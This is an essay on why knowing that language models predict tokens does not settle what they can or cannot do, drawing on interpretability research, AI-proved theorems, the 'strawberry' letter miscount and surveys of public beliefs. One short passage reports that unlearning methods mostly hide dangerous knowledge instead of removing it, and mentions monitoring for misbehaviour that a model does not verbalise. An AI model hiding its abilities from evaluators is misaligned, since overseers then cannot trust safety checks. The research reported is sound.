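Step 1 is true, and step 3 is plausible for something like the word suggestions on an old phone, but step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Step 1 specifies the input (tokens) and the output (probabilities), but not how the model gets from one to the other. To give a high probability to the right number after "4,817 × 362 =", a model needs some way to arrive at 1,743,754, and probably few texts contain that product.

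A model also couldn't store what usually follows every possible passage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table covering every possible run of 20 tokens would need 10<sup>100</sup> rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most long prompts are new, so the model has to calculate its probabilities from something more general than a record of past text.

The number of layers does set a limit. A model with 60 layers has 60 rounds of calculation to produce each token, however hard the question is. But it can write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do on paper. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, with enough written steps, this kind of network can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The theorem shows that suitable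 weights exist, but training may not find them.

Other evidence comes from looking inside trained models. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes 2025 research in which Claude planned ahead to make lines of verse rhyme, choosing earlier tokens to suit a later one even though it produced them one at a time. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

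There are also counterexamples to the conclusion in step 4. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. The theorem states, roughly, that no efficient method built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of the numbers in a square table. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had treated the problem as a warm-up for the P versus NP question since the late 1970s. Three days earlier, after Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocked the nickname "stochastic parrots" for language models, which comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

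If finding a new proof of an old conjecture counts as reasoning, step 4 is false. The proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, but checking alone could not have found them. Trying random sequences of tokens until Lean accepted one would take longer than the age of the universe. If someone defines reasoning to require conscious understanding, the argument may still hold, but it no longer predicts any task the model will fail at.

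The next-word description also cannot explain which tasks a model fails at. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, adds that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. The next-word description applies equally to the problems it solved and the ones it didn't.

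### A limit that took over 45 years to prove

VP ≠ VNP is itself a limit on what a mechanism can do. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. Changing the plus to a minus gives the determinant, ad − bc, which engineers use often. For larger tables, both add up one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, except that the determinant subtracts half of the products. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> such products.

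The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts that need only thousands of operations. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The best known method needs far more operations than this minimum.

Everyone who worked on the problem knew the whole mechanism, adding and multiplying, but finding out what it couldn't do efficiently took decades. The limit applies only to that mechanism. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow points out that ordinary circuits, which combine bits with AND, OR and NOT, may be much more powerful, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that uses them.

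People sometimes mistake the lack of a known method for a limit. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Most experts believe no fast method exists, which is what P ≠ NP would mean, but nobody has proved it. A related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, set a stricter limit on how fast a computer could solve such problems. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026. Aaronson then lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

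### Counting letters in tokens

Sometimes you can predict a failure from a fact about the mechanism. In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it has three. One of OpenAI's systems for dividing text splits the word into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives a code number for each token that doesn't show its letters, so it has to learn each token's spelling separately, from texts that happen to discuss spelling.

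In 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen blamed tokens for a similar weakness in GPT-3, which wrote fluent poems that didn't rhyme. So people who knew how models process text could expect trouble with letters and sounds long before the strawberry example became famous.

They couldn't have predicted the details, though. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) found that most models could apparently spell their tokens but had difficulty using the spelling to manipulate text. *Why Do Large Language Models Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that models could identify which letters a word contained but often miscounted those that appeared more than once. Tokens explain why a model has no direct access to letters, but they don't explain why a model that can spell a word miscounts its letters.

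Current models still read tokens, but the leading ones usually count letters correctly. They can spell the word out first, so that each letter becomes a separate token, and then count. A model with access to Python can also run `"strawberry".count("r")`, which gives 3. "Strawberry" is now a poor test because many texts contain the answer. Counting the letters in an unusual word without writing out any steps is harder.

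### Three games on one processor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether a complete record of a machine's parts would reveal how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the methods of brain research to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. The simulation recorded what each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors did while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. No neuroscientist has data this complete on a brain, and other people already knew how the processor works.

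In one test, researchers removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games still started, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of about as many others made no difference. Some of the remaining few hundred stopped only one game when removed. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as full adders, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". One game may have needed a particular addition that the others didn't.

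Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although they had no special role in producing the picture. Searches for overall patterns found a few real signals, such as the processor's clock. None of the methods recovered the levels an engineer would use to explain the chip, from gates through adders and registers to instructions.

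The record of the transistors was complete, but it didn't show which groups of them to treat as one part or which differences in voltage to ignore. An engineer knows both from the contracts between layers. The simulation existed only because enthusiasts had photographed a real 6502 and worked out its circuit, so people can interpret a chip if they know what to look for. Brains may also be easier to understand than processors in some ways, because they have more specialised regions.

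Even a perfect explanation of how the chip worked wouldn't have listed everything it could do. The chip can run any program written for it that fits in memory, including games nobody had written when it went on sale.

### Reading a network's neurons

Researchers who study language models have the same kind of access. They can record every neuron, switch any of them off, and run the model on any text. A neuron here is a small unit that combines many numbers into one, called its activation, and passes it on.

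For years the results were discouraging. One well-known neuron, from a network that recognised images, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons to save space, so they studied combinations of neurons instead, which they found by training a second network. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. According to Newsroom America's 2026 report on the essay, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

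Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model. He calls his new view a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which some people would count as one job and others wouldn't.

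Several studies support parts of this view:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers could trace a model's behaviour to as few single neurons as learned combinations.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used them to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
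- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, did their work in an Anthropic fellowship programme. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated ideas at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model, which made its predictions only 2.9% worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this test to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, although these were a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so explaining one token may get harder as models grow.

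A method can also produce a convincing explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that several popular methods do this for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that appeared to find a dead salmon responding to human emotions.

Even correct descriptions of every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Jonas and Kording would recognise this difficulty, because what a single transistor does is well understood but how thousands of them work together is much harder to explain. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a strong connection between two parts of a network may look important even if the two are never active together. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research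 Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

It is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computers, and then check that it fails questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Looking at the neurons corrected the false impression that the model had lost the ability. To show that a model lacks an ability, researchers would have to rule out every combination of neurons that might produce it.

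Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that seeing inside models will help people set bounds on the errors those models might make. None of these studies sets such a bound for a large model, and some researchers have moved to narrower goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls a case in which attempts at near-complete understanding were useless, but comparing a model's activations on two prompts worked. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has also turned from trying to explain whole models towards more immediate safety work, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

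### What people think chatbots do

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked US adults what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. The most accurate option, that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned, was chosen by 28%. Another 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

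Someone who pictures a chatbot as a database will expect the same answer every time and may not suspect that it has invented a book or a court case. But many chatbots now search the web before answering, so "looks it up" is sometimes partly right. People who chose the accurate option may conclude that a chatbot can't reason, which would make their predictions worse.

For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn and colleagues told each of 310 people that a chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. Those who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy and more effective. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random and changed nothing else, so the belief must have caused the difference. But this was a belief about the chatbot's motives, and teaching people how a chatbot works might not have the same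 effect.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed more magical to them, although they didn't think it was more capable. Knowledge of AI in general isn't the same as knowledge of its mechanism, and people who know more may differ in many other ways.

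The same difficulty affects Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), which compared the company's staff with US adults. When surveyed in August, the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who replied expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

We can't tell from the survey whether technical knowledge explains the gap, because the groups differ in other ways too. Anthropic's staff may have joined because they already expected rapid progress. They work among people who expect it too, see models before the public does, and gain financially if the company succeeds. Some of them do jobs that need little technical knowledge. A fairer test would be to teach a random half of a group how language models work and then ask everyone for forecasts.

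Experts with similar knowledge also disagree about the future. Fortnow doubts that AI will settle P versus NP soon, while Aaronson, who works in the same field and saw the same proofs, won't rule out it happening next week. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow quotes a 2022 article in which he wrote that an AI able to fill in the details of his proofs was a long way off. He admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

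### Facts that set firm limits

Some facts about a mechanism do show what it can't do. They usually concern information that never reaches it, a fixed amount of storage, or a limit that somebody has proved:

| Fact about the mechanism | What it rules out | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads a limited number of tokens at once | Using anything in a long document that falls outside them | Software finds the relevant passage and passes it on |
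| Training ended on a certain date | Knowing the result of a coin toss after that date | A web search |
| A 64-bit number has 2<sup>64</sup> possible patterns | Storing every fraction exactly | A format that uses more memory |
| A method uses only additions and multiplications | Computing the permanent efficiently | Perhaps a method that also uses other operations |

Facts about the parts, such as that neurons multiply and add, don't set a comparable limit on what a system can do, because the same parts can do very different things in different arrangements. A model's training goal doesn't set one either, since it doesn't specify how the model should achieve it. Past failures are better evidence than either, but only about the models that failed.

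Every limit in the table applies to one component, but people usually use a whole product. A chatbot that can search the web, run code and keep notes can overcome the first three limits. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can do a job should find out which tools it has, then try it on examples whose answers they already know.
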